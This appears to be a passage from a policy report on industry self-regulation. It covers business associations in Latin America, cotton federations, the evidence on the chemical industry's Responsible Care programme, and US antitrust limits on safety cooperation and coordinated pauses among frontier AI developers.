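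A collection of existing case studies can't show how often these conditions produce a strong association. Schneider (2004), in *Business Politics and the State in Twentieth-Century Latin America*, made a more controlled comparison by following the main associations in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Mexico through the century. These countries had a common heritage and faced similar economic problems, yet business was well organised in only three of them. He concentrated on voluntary associations that united firms from many sectors, because Olson's theory implies they should be rare and short-lived.

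Schneider judged an association's strength by its staff, the time business leaders gave it and its ability to reconcile members' interests. Staff numbers alone would be a poor measure. He classed a Mexican council of about 40 leading capitalists as strong even though it had no staff, while he classed Argentina's main industrial association, with about 50 staff, as weak.

His clearest comparison is between coffee growers in Brazil and Colombia. In 1924 Brazilian officials created a Coffee Institute that took over much of the management of the trade without organised participation by growers. In 1928 Colombian officials instead put Federacafe, a growers' association founded the year before, in charge of marketing coffee, providing credit to growers and controlling an earmarked tax. Federacafe eventually employed about 3,500 people and established Colombian coffee at the expensive end of the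 world market. Brazil, the largest producer, sold mostly cheaper coffee, and its growers had little collective influence. Colombia also depended more on coffee, and its coffee regions were different, so the choice made in the 1920s does not explain the whole contrast.

Schneider concludes that "states organized or disorganized business". Firms often founded associations when they disliked a government's reforms, but the associations became strong only if officials consulted them or gave them public functions or money. Chile's military government shut associations out of policymaking between 1975 and 1982. After 1983 it appointed their representatives to government posts and created forums where they regularly met officials (Schneider 2010, *Business Politics and PolicyMaking in Contemporary Latin America*).

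The cause could also run the other way, because officials have more reason to consult an association that is already strong. In the 1990s Mexican officials met business associations thousands of times while negotiating the North American trade agreement. Brazilian and Argentine officials negotiated their own regional agreement largely alone, partly because their industrial associations were too weak to speak for business. Schneider's best reply, in a later chapter of his book, *Economic Governance and Varieties of Capitalism*, is that associations were almost always founded or transformed around the time of some state action. But he counts threats and unintended effects as state actions, and in a turbulent century most associations would have been founded or transformed near one anyway. Reverse causation is a less likely explanation in the coffee case, since Federacafe was too new to have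 earned its powers through a long record.

### What members fear and what they gain

A body is easier to hold together if one member's failure hurts all the others, because each firm then has a reason to pay for checks on the weakest members and to accept checks on itself. Nuclear utilities shared this risk after Three Mile Island, wherever their plants were. In the 1920s, by contrast, when a New England cotton mill closed, southern mills lost a competitor in a market with too much cloth, so the members of the Cotton-Textile Institute had little reason to keep each other in business. A threat from outside the industry, such as a shortage of raw material, can also bring rivals together, but it gives them less reason to inspect each other.

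Members also need selective benefits, which non-members don't receive. In 1927 the mining chamber of Chihuahua, in northern Mexico, complained to a government minister that merchants shunned chambers of commerce. Schneider's *States and Collective Action*, another chapter of the book, quotes its letter. The merchants reasoned that every merchant would benefit from anything a chamber won for commerce, but only its members would face reprisals if it quarrelled with the authorities.

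Most strong Latin American associations offered some benefit. Federacafe controlled its tax, Argentina's ranchers ran a registry of pedigree cattle, and the Mexican council of capitalists had a monthly lunch with ministers. Schneider found that the most valuable benefits usually came from the state. Without official help, an association can offer directories, trade fairs and group insurance, but a commercial company or a regional association may be able to sell the same things. A national body is more secure if no regional association can supply its main benefit.

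Members will lobby whoever hands out a valuable benefit. In Turkey, the government let a textile association divide export quotas among firms. A committee allocated the quotas in front of other members, which made it hard to favour friends (Schneider 2013, *Institutions for Effective Business-Government Collaboration*).

### Seats, dues and staff

No region or large firm should be able to run the body for itself. Brazil's national industry confederation gave small regions too much power. Every state had one vote, so a tiny rural state counted for as much as São Paulo, whose firms produced half or more of the country's industrial output. The industry federations had enough money, because they received a 1% payroll tax for training workers, but the confederation's leaders did not have to answer to most of the industry. One of them, Albano Franco, was also a senator and voted for a tax increase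 that industry strongly opposed.

If votes simply follow output, the largest region can ignore the rest. A workable compromise gives larger firms more votes but reserves some seats or special rights for smaller ones. Large firms that keep losing votes may stay and pay their dues, but send junior people to meetings and do their serious business through another association. The split of dues also matters, because a firm that pays half the budget can get its way by threatening to leave.

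Neutral technical staff help rivals work together, because members who trust the staff do not have to trust each other. An official with no ties to any member can look at several firms' data and propose a compromise without seeming to favour one region. On a coffee council in the Mexican state of Oaxaca, the director and technical staff kept members from sharing out projects as political favours, according to research that Schneider cites. NASD's staff lacked this independence at the time of the Nasdaq scandal.

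Staff can also become too independent. Members see little of the staff's daily work, so managers may use the association's money for their own purposes. Regular meetings and working groups help members monitor the staff. They also make bargaining easier, since a region that concedes on one issue can expect a concession on the next.

### Secrets, prices and output

Firms will share useful information only if they expect the body to protect it. A confidentiality rule helps, but Schneider argues that members trust it only after they have seen others keep it. This favours small groups in which the same people meet often. Staff at Thailand's productivity institute had to build trust before companies would give them the production data needed to compare factories. Fear of lawsuits made American offshore oil companies wary of sharing data.

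A small group meeting in private can talk frankly about its mistakes, but it can also trade favours. Adding labour unions, more companies or journalists would make favours harder to hide, but firms would also say less. Schneider finds no general solution, and suggests relying partly on members who have their own reasons to object when a rival gets special treatment.

The body should also stay away from prices and output. An agreement to produce less invites free riding, especially by the firms with the lowest costs. Many technical standards don't have this problem. Once manufacturers have agreed on the size of a pipe thread, a firm that uses another size mostly hurts itself. Safety standards fall between the two, because a firm can save money by skimping on an expensive procedure while its rivals share the damage to the industry's reputation. A safety body therefore needs more enforcement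 than a committee on pipe threads, but it does not have to ask its members to give up sales. The Cotton-Textile Institute lost much of its support after asking its members to do so.

Associations have sometimes helped control prices when officials took part. In the late 1980s Mexico's government, unions and main business association agreed on limits to wages and prices. Inflation fell from over 100% to below 20% within the first year. The retailers' association helped check that shops complied. Argentina and Brazil tried similar agreements without any real effect on inflation, and Schneider thinks one reason was that they lacked economy-wide associations. But the Mexican firms had their government's approval, which American firms would not have for a private agreement on prices.

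### A government that will act if the body does not

Firms are more likely to accept a standard they dislike if they expect something worse from the government. The utilities that founded NERC had less to fear, because the law proposed in 1967 never passed.

The government also has to avoid side deals with individual firms. Schneider warns that if some firms can get policies changed on their own, the association loses credibility and others may leave it. Each large construction firm in São Paulo could usually call on at least one congressman for help with the federal bureaucracy, but the industry could not get these congressmen to vote together for the housing and highway programmes that all the firms wanted. Officials can also undermine an association by passing over its leaders when they choose whom to consult. When President Lula's incoming government in Brazil set up a council on economic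 and social policy, nearly two-thirds of the business members did not lead associations, and the head of the national industry confederation was not invited.

The government did worse damage in Argentina, where President Juan Perón outlawed the main industrial association, which had grown strong by the 1940s, and created rivals to it. Later governments took turns repressing one side or the other, and business remained divided for the rest of the century. A firm in that position has good reason to put little money into any association, since the next government may close it.

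### Two bodies that began without a government request

English cotton spinners founded an international federation without the government help they had asked for. In December 1903, during a shortage of raw cotton that speculators had made worse, they decided to approach spinners abroad. They asked the prime minister, Arthur Balfour, to help summon a congress, but he declined. They had only about three weeks left to send invitations, but 65 delegates from nine European countries came to Zurich in 1904, according to the official report of the second International Cotton Congress (1905).

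The spinners competed to sell yarn, but they all had to buy cotton. Charles Macara, the federation's president, calculated that every extra halfpenny on the price of a pound of cotton cost the world's users £16 million a year. Because they shared an interest as buyers, the spinners found it easier to cooperate across borders than American mills did when trying to limit each other's sales.

The federation also allocated committee seats carefully. England's main spinning federation was about to represent nearly a third of the world's cotton spindles, but England took only two of the ten places on the international committee. One went to Macara and the other to Henry Higson, whose north Lancashire association had stayed outside the English federation. Neighbours who had failed to unite in England could therefore sit on the same committee. England still had considerable influence because it supplied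 the chairman and the honorary secretary, and the office was in Manchester. The international federation hired a full-time secretary who knew its three official languages.

Its founders were delegates from existing associations, and Macara said that the English one alone had taken years of discouraging work. British ministers later helped distribute the first congress's reports around the world. *A Common Brotherhood for Their Mutual Benefit* (Robins, 2015) stresses the social ties among the members and credits the federation with some success in collective negotiations. The federation still exists as the International Textile Manufacturers' Federation.

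The National Cotton Council had to unite different branches of one trade. American farmers, ginners (who separate the fibre from the seed), merchants, warehouse owners and cottonseed crushers each had their own associations and often wanted opposite things. A large crop lowered the price farmers received but gave the others more cotton to handle. In 1937 farmers grew nearly 19 million bales, then a record American crop, and exports afterwards fell to their lowest level in half a century. The Mississippi Encyclopedia's *National Cotton Council of America* describes how leaders in the Mississippi Delta used the crisis to argue for a common body.

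The cotton council's organizers met resistance from west of the Mississippi River, especially from Texans who were protective of their territory and leadership. In November 1938, 86 delegates from 14 states agreed on a plan in Memphis. A policy needed two-thirds majorities, and each of the industry's five branches could veto it. Each state unit would pay two cents a bale, so the states that grew the most cotton paid the most. The council aimed to increase consumption of American cotton and cottonseed, which would help all five branches. It held its first convention in Dallas, which may have pleased the Texans.

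No federal official appears to have asked for the council, but public office and public money helped it. Its first president, the planter Oscar Johnston, had organised a federal cotton pool and sold 2.4 million bales of the government's cotton without causing prices to collapse. Because of his reputation, people who distrusted each other were willing to listen to the organisers. Mississippi's governor also pledged money to get the work started.

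Neither body had to close a member's plant or make it pay for repairs. The council's veto would be dangerous in a safety body, because the branch with the worst record could block the standard it failed to meet. The two cases suggest that private leaders can bring rivals together to buy, promote or negotiate, but they are much weaker evidence that rivals will police each other without government backing.

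The scores below are judgements. They describe the Cotton-Textile Institute before 1933 and NERC since it gained legal powers.

| Body | Failure hurts all | Selective benefit | Balanced seats and dues | Neutral staff | Secrets protected | No role in prices or output | Government ready to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton federation (1904) | Partly: outside shortage | Partly: useful contacts | Yes: England limited its seats | Partly: Manchester office | Untested: no inspections | Partly: wanted cheaper cotton | No: Balfour declined |
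| Cotton-Textile Institute | No: closures helped rivals | Weak: promotion helped everyone | Yes: leaders from both regions | Yes: outside president | Untested: mainly statistics | No: tried to cut output | No: Hoover opposed compulsion |
| National Cotton Council | Partly: shared slump | Partly: vote on policy | Yes: veto for each branch | Partly: planter as president | Untested: no inspections | Yes: promoted consumption | No: industry acted alone |
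| INPO | Yes: accidents threaten every plant | Yes: insurance cover | Partly: utilities run the board | Mostly: permanent inspectors | Yes: unpublished grades | Yes: plant operations only | Yes: NRC can close reactors |
| Center for Offshore Safety | Partly: companies' risks differ | Weak: free documents | No: API's board in charge | Partly: housed within API | Partly: fear of lawsuits | Yes: safety audits | Partly: membership optional |
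| FINRA | Partly: fraud damages trust | Yes: right to trade | Yes: seats by firm size | Yes: professional regulators | Partly: publishes accusations | Yes: regulates conduct | Yes: SEC can change rules |
| NERC | Yes: blackouts spread | Unnecessary: rules bind outsiders | Yes: weighted votes | Yes: independent trustees | Partly: fines discourage frankness | Yes: grid reliability | Yes: FERC can demand standards |

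## Do industry safety bodies change what their members do?

Most of the statistical evidence comes from one programme in the American chemical industry. Most chemical companies did not join it, whereas every nuclear utility joined INPO, so researchers can compare members' plants with similar plants owned by other companies. For the comparison they can use figures on factories' toxic emissions, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has collected since 1987.

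### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The chemical industry's reputation was already falling in the United States, where the share of the public with a favourable opinion of it dropped from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies. According to Jennifer Nash, trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public and government consider untrustworthy, lacking in self-control or inherently unsafe.

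The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, launched Responsible Care in response. Its members ratified the programme in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The programme's six codes listed more than 100 management practices on subjects such as emergency planning, pollution and transport.

The codes required companies to follow certain practices but set no targets for the results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much. A company could have complied by using less paper in its offices, as Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. Each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the report. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association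 could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

Campaigners tested the programme in 1992 by telephoning 192 member plants with nine questions about their safety and environmental policies, which members were supposed to make public. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that the association introduced peer review in 1996, but the reviewers did not audit companies or look for breaches of regulations. When the campaigners repeated their calls in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were able and willing to give the information.

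### Did members cut pollution faster?

King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. One hundred and thirty of these companies belonged to Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 did in 1996. Members tended to be large and owned about a third of the plants.

A pound of arsenic does more harm than a pound of rubbing alcohol, so King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. They calculated each plant's yearly emissions as

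E = Σ w<sub>c</sub>e<sub>c</sub>

where e<sub>c</sub> is the number of pounds of a chemical that the plant released and w<sub>c</sub> is its weight. The weight is one divided by the size of accidental spill, in pounds, that triggers federal emergency rules. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts 5,000 times as much.

King and Lenox then estimated how much a plant with a given number of employees would normally emit in each branch of the industry and each year. A plant that emitted more than predicted got a positive score, and one that emitted less got a negative score. They averaged each company's plant scores, giving larger plants more weight, and measured how much the company's score improved from one year to the next.

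Members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox estimated the gap at 0.045 points a year, after adjusting for size, existing emissions and other differences. The gap is small compared with the standard deviation of yearly changes, which was about 0.4 points, but it is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with itself at different times. That method controls for differences between companies that stay constant over time, but it can estimate the effect of membership only from companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. King and Lenox described the evidence that members improved more slowly as weak. They were more confident that membership had not made companies improve faster.

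The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions still fell by nearly half. Non-members' annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by about two. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn attention to the companies outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members would understate its benefit. Lenox later attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

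### Joining for cover and slackening inside

King and Lenox suggest two ways in which a programme without penalties can fail. A company with a poor record may join because membership makes it look like everyone else, a problem economists call adverse selection. If the company later has an accident or is sued, it can also cite the programme as evidence that it followed accepted practice.

Members were dirtier than non-members of similar size in the same line of business. They also tended to work in dirtier branches of the industry and to have better-known names, which King and Lenox measured by asking business students which companies they recognised. But the 1990 figures are weak evidence that companies joined to shield themselves from criticism, because companies already in the association had to adopt the programme or leave the association. Companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 are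 better evidence. They too were dirtier than non-members, but so were the companies that left. King and Lenox found no rush of dirty companies into the programme, and no sign that clean ones were leaving to protect their reputations.

The other problem, moral hazard, arises after a company joins. Membership can relieve pressure from neighbours, campaigners and regulators, so the company may do less to reduce pollution. If outsiders can't see what each plant does, the company still keeps the good publicity. Members' slower improvement fits this explanation, but the figures do not show why managers made their decisions. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than others, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

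In *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) describes both problems, along with free riding, as particular challenges for self-regulation. He draws partly on a comparison of four trade associations' programmes that he published with Nash in 2003. In principle, the power to expel members should discourage companies from joining to hide a poor record, since a public expulsion would draw attention to it. Responsible Care offers little evidence on this because its association had not used the power.

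### Pollution and accidents gave different answers

King and Lenox's comparison is hard to interpret because companies choose whether to join. The programme will look less effective than it is if companies that struggle to cut pollution are more likely to join, and more effective than it is if companies that already plan to cut pollution are more likely to join.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for influences on a plant's membership that should not directly affect its pollution. For example, if local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey leads Dow to join, Dow's plant in Louisiana also becomes a member, for reasons unrelated to its own pollution. Comparing such plants with similar non-members gives a better estimate of the effect of membership.

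On average, members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equalled roughly four years of decline. But the size of the estimate depends on the method. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a smaller sample and measured air pollution per employee, and most of its results showed no statistically significant difference. Neither version found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

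The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found a more favourable result for accidents. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* counted accidents that killed at least one worker or sent three to hospital. Although members' plants had more of these accidents, 1.59 per 100 plants a year compared with 1.12 at other plants, the members' plants may also have been more dangerous to begin with.

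To allow for this, they used the share of a company's toxic emissions that federal law already required it to control more strictly. A company with a high share would have to spend the money anyway, so joining the programme cost it less. The share should therefore affect whether a company joined, but not how many of its workers were hurt. On this basis, they estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a 69% reduction.

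There are good reasons to doubt the size of this effect. The estimate was significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than usual. It also implies that, without the programme, members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants, almost four times the rate for non-members. Another method, which compared members' plants with similar plants owned by non-members, found a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

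Still, the programme plausibly did more to improve safety than to cut pollution. Preventing an accident can save a company money on insurance and legal claims, and managers can sometimes do it by paying closer attention. Cutting toxic emissions often means buying new equipment, and if the emissions are legal, the company may get nothing back. Workers also have their own reasons to want a safer plant.

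Any early effect on accidents seems to have faded. Li, Khanna and Vidovic applied a similar method to the years 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents. They suggest that the programme may have helped mainly its early members, or that other companies had caught up.

### What happened after outside certification?

By 2002 the association was changing the programme. Terry Yosie answered King and Lenox's criticism in the Duke Chronicle by pointing to a new security programme with outside checks and a modern management system that had replaced the old codes. From 2005 every member had to have an independent auditor certify its management system. Members had until the end of 2007 to get their first certification, and had to renew it every three years after that.

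This gave researchers a clearer before-and-after test. They could measure how members' plants changed after 2005 and subtract the change at other plants over the same period. If a new regulation or a recession affected both groups equally, the subtraction would remove its effect.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found that certification had, on average, no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents at 1,136 plants. Both results held when the researchers accounted for the fact that companies chose whether to join.

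These findings cast serious doubt on the idea that hiring outside auditors is enough, although certification could have had a small benefit that was hidden by ordinary variation between plants. The auditors certified members' management systems, so a company could pass by setting goals and checking its progress, without reaching any common level of emissions. Auditors who tested whether plants met such a level might have had more effect.

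Evidence on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management that also uses outside auditors, is more encouraging. Li, Khanna and Vidovic cite two studies, by Potoski and Prakash and by Toffel, in which certified plants improved their environmental performance. But ISO 14001 certification is voluntary, whereas Responsible Care's members had to get certified to stay in their association. The plants that volunteered may have been readier to change.

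### Why the effects are hard to measure

Government rules covered 13% of the activities in the original Responsible Care programme in 1988 and 75% by 2002. OSHA, the federal workplace regulator, introduced a rule on dangerous chemical processes in 1992, partly because of Bhopal. Non-members therefore had to do much of what members had promised. The programme could have had some effect in its early years and little later, even if its members kept every promise.

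Serious accidents are also too rare to be a good measure of most companies' safety. At the non-members' rate, an owner of 20 plants would have had one about every four and a half years. If a safety body halved that rate, the owner might need decades of records to be confident the change wasn't luck. Disasters on the scale of Bhopal are much rarer. Researchers therefore study smaller accidents or routine emissions, but a company can reduce either without reducing its risk of a catastrophe.

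Even plentiful data can be poor. King and Lenox relied partly on companies' reports of how their production had changed since the previous year. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found these reports unreliable because a plant whose output had fallen by 20% might enter 0.8, 8 or 80 on the form.

### Penalties, audits and government inspectors

King and Lenox concluded that industry programmes are hard to sustain without explicit penalties. Their results fit that conclusion but do not test it directly, because Responsible Care never penalised anyone. King and Lenox rely partly on a contrast with INPO, whose members faced the NRC, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". But nuclear utilities were also fewer than chemical companies and competed less with each other, so the regulator was not the only difference.

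King and Lenox suggest giving "informed outsiders", who have no commercial interest in the result but know enough to judge it, the power to punish. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes use pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation to discipline members. He added that the more successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance. The later studies of Responsible Care suggest that such checks have little effect on their own.

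The case for government inspection has more direct support. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act, some of which had promised to police themselves. Plants were more likely to keep the promise if regulators were closely watching them and their competitors. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of penalties. Plants with a history of breaking the rules had the most to improve but were less likely to follow through.

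A government may therefore be able to frighten companies into founding a safety body without getting them to behave more safely. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement. Regular inspections, unlike a one-off threat, continue after the companies have signed up.

Public reporting also makes it easier to catch companies that break their promises. King and Lenox could check Responsible Care's members only because the EPA had collected emissions data from both members and non-members. They warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries.

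## When does cooperation on safety break antitrust law?

Responsible Care's record suggests that an industry safety body needs penalties, but in a private body competitors impose them on each other. Refusing to certify a product can keep a dangerous design off the market, but it can also shut out a cheaper rival. American antitrust law is meant to stop companies from excluding rivals this way while still allowing honest safety work.

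### Two ways of judging an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids any contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the section only to unreasonable restraints. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), the lawyer Nicholas Felstead describes the two main tests courts use.

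Some agreements are illegal per se, which means a court condemns them without asking whether they did harm or had a good purpose. Agreements to fix prices, divide a market or restrict output usually fall into this group. Judges consider them so likely to hurt customers that examining each one isn't worth the effort.

Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason". They look at what the agreement did in its particular market and ask whether the benefits to competition outweigh the harm.

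Safety does not automatically count as such a benefit. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose ethics code stopped members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competing on price would lead engineers to cut corners and design unsafe structures. The Court refused to accept an argument that competition itself was the danger, and said the society should take it to Congress. This is awkward for AI developers, because the usual argument for a joint slowdown is also that competition makes them careless.

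Courts sometimes apply the rule of reason to an agreement that would normally be illegal per se. Universities, for example, have to agree on the rules of football before they can sell any games. In 1984 the Supreme Court therefore weighed the effects of their joint limits on televised games, but it still struck the limits down.

Both tests require an agreement. A developer that decides alone to delay a model does not break Section 1, even if its rivals then do the same. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private parties can all bring cases, so a company can still be sued even if the federal government approves of its plans. Private parties can normally collect three times their losses.

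### Sharing test results

Developers that share only safety test results run little risk of breaking antitrust law. Felstead expects most joint testing and exchanges of incident reports to survive a legal challenge. The danger comes from commercial information disclosed along with the results. A company that tests a rival's unreleased model learns how capable the model is and perhaps when it will go on sale, and could set its own prices and launch dates to match.

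In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a contract to test each other's models, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). It would cover only models already on sale, and neither company would keep the other's data. These limits reduce the antitrust risk, but the first also means the tests would come too late to stop a dangerous release.

Bolt, nut and rivet makers formed an association on Herbert Hoover's advice and agreed on standard sizes, but the government later accused them of fixing prices through discounts, allowances and freight charges. The industry lost $3 million in 1925 and made $7 million in 1930. By then, the government charged, the association's members controlled 95% of the business. In 1931 a federal judge ordered the association to dissolve, as TIME reported.

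The charge concerned the members' pricing, not their standard sizes, although identical products make it easier for rivals to agree on a price. The association accepted the order to avoid a long trial, so no court tested the evidence. It also promised to organise a new association immediately.

### Writing a standard and refusing a rival

Courts usually judge joint standards under the rule of reason, because buyers benefit when products fit together or meet a known level of safety. Companies risk breaking antitrust law when they use a standards body to exclude a competitor.

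The National Fire Protection Association's electrical code approved steel tubing to protect wiring in buildings. In 1980 the association's members were due to vote on approving plastic tubing as well. Steel producers spent more than $100,000 to get 230 people to join the association and vote against the change. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

A plastics manufacturer sued Allied Tube, the largest producer of steel tubing. The jury found that Allied Tube had broken none of the association's rules and had acted partly out of a belief that plastic was unsafe, but still held it liable. Allied Tube argued that because many local governments copy the code into their building rules, its actions amounted to lobbying, which is generally exempt from antitrust law. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1988 because the voters belonged to a private association and many of them stood to gain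 from the result.

A standards body can also be liable for what its volunteers do. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) writes a safety code for boilers. A small company, Hydrolevel, sold a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low, after a short delay. An executive of the leading maker of such devices was vice-chairman of the ASME committee that interpreted the relevant part of the code. In 1971 he helped write a letter asking ASME whether a delay was acceptable. The committee's chairman drafted a reply implying that it was not, and the leading maker's salesmen used the reply to discourage Hydrolevel's customers.

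In 1982 the Supreme Court held ASME liable, even though the society had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it. The Court reasoned that liability would give such organisations a reason to watch their volunteers. A body for AI developers would need to watch its volunteers too, because many of the people who know how to test the most capable models work for the companies that sell them.

An earlier case, Radiant Burners (1961), concerned an outright refusal to certify. The company said the American Gas Association had twice denied its heater a seal of approval, using tests that rival manufacturers influenced. Gas utilities then refused to supply gas for it. The Supreme Court let the case go ahead and treated the alleged joint refusal as illegal per se. In 1985 it limited that approach mainly to groups with market power or control over something their rivals need to compete.

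If cloud providers or government agencies refused to use models without a certificate from an AI developers' body, being denied one could put a small developer out of business. The body would then need to show that it had applied the same objective test to everyone. Ideally, developers could appeal its decisions to people who didn't work for a competitor.

Madhavi Singh sees a similar risk in Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave more than 40 companies access to an unreleased model to find and fix security flaws. Google, for example, could use the model to secure its browser before smaller rivals secured theirs. Singh argues that leaving those rivals out could amount to an illegal group boycott. But a boycott requires a joint decision, and a single company can usually choose its own customers, so the claim would be much weaker if Anthropic alone picked the members.

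### Agreeing to delay a product

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the Automobile Manufacturers Association and the four largest American carmakers over their joint work on pollution controls. They had agreed in 1955 to share patents on the equipment without charging each other royalties. The government alleged that they had also agreed not to compete in developing the devices, and to install them only on dates that suited them all. In 1964, for example, they told California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 model year. After the state approved devices from independent manufacturers, the carmakers found they could fit them a year earlier.

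The companies settled that autumn without admitting the charges. The consent decree, a court-enforceable settlement, barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls and from exchanging confidential technical information about those controls. It also required them to license their existing patents free to anyone who asked.

The case never went to trial, so it is better evidence of what prosecutors would attack than of what the law forbids. Under the patent agreement, a carmaker that invented a better device had to give it to its rivals, so each had less reason to invent one. AI developers that pooled all their safety research could weaken their own incentives in the same way.

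A joint pause in AI development would delay a product that might be dangerous, whereas the carmakers allegedly delayed safety equipment. A court applying the per se rule would not consider that difference. Felstead examines a 2023 proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett for pauses triggered by outside tests. If the tests showed that a model had dangerous abilities, its developer would stop work on it, and other developers would stop work on similar models, until adequate safeguards were in place. The antitrust risk depends on what makes the companies stop.

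| Version | Why companies pause | Risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each decides alone, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Contract between developers | They have promised each other | Considerable, and possibly illegal per se |
| Shared auditor | Each has promised the same outside auditor | Still a risk, but objective tests would help the companies' case |
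| Legal requirement | A law or regulation orders it | None |

Hiring a shared auditor doesn't remove the risk, because one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. Felstead also points to the promise in OpenAI's charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project close to building AI that outperforms people at most valuable work. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it could hardly assist a rival without the rival's agreement, and Section 1 could apply to that agreement.

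### Legal protection for joint work

The 1984 law on joint research ventures, now called the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, requires courts to judge these ventures under the rule of reason. A venture that has notified the government pays only actual losses, not triple damages, if it loses a case, and may recover its legal fees if it wins.

The act covers experiments, testing and the exchange of research information, so a joint project to design safety tests would probably qualify. But it protects only companies that are making or carrying out a contract, which leaves out informal cooperation. It also excludes exchanges of price and sales information that the research doesn't reasonably require, and agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of members' products. A promise to hold back a model would therefore get no protection. Felstead suggests that Congress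 could exempt safety pauses if they were temporary, transparent and open to review.

In 2004 Congress extended the act to standards organisations, including when they interpret standards and use them to certify products. To qualify, an organisation must be open, balance different interests, work by consensus and allow appeals. A few AI developers writing standards in private would probably not meet those conditions. The extension protects the organisation but not the companies that take part in it. Under the 2004 rules, ASME might have owed Hydrolevel only its actual losses, but the rival whose executive helped write the letter would still have faced triple damages.

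Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan. The department can answer quickly, as it did during the COVID-19 pandemic, when it issued several letters allowing medical suppliers to work together on protective equipment. It has recently revived the practice, according to *What To Know As DOJ Antitrust Biz Review Letters Return* (Phelan, Folio and Worth, 2026). A favourable letter makes a federal case much less likely, but the department can change its mind, and the letter does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs.

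The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection in exchange for closer supervision. If the president finds that conditions may directly threaten national defence, officials can ask companies to make a voluntary agreement. The attorney general must find that no less restrictive arrangement would achieve the same purpose, and government officials must run the meetings. Companies then have a defence against antitrust suits over what they do under the agreement. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure for medical supplies in 2020.

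This is the only existing route that might protect a joint pause. But the government has mostly used it to secure supplies, so an agreement to hold back a product would be a new use. Developers also can't start the process without the government.

In December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their 2000 guidelines for companies that want to collaborate, and they have had no general guidance in force since. The guidelines treated some joint research as safe from antitrust challenge if at least three independent research efforts could compete with it. Felstead doubts that this would have helped the leading AI developers, which have few comparable competitors. In February 2026 the agencies asked the public what new guidelines should contain, and they were still working on them in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

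Some states would resist special treatment for AI. The attorneys general of 11 states and the District of Columbia opposed exceptions for particular industries, according to Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations*. They wanted the agencies to keep judging most collaborations case by case.

### Do AI developers need a waiver?

Anthropic had been asking regulators since 2024 to say which kinds of safety cooperation were lawful. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), Felstead argues that legal uncertainty alone can deter companies from cooperating, even if they would probably win in court. He points to a 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only ones the public could already buy. He suggests they may have set this limit because they feared antitrust scrutiny. But they could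 equally have wanted to protect trade secrets, so the example is weak evidence of how much antitrust law deters them.

By June 2026 the discussion had moved from testing to pausing. Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause in AI development, and Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent it.

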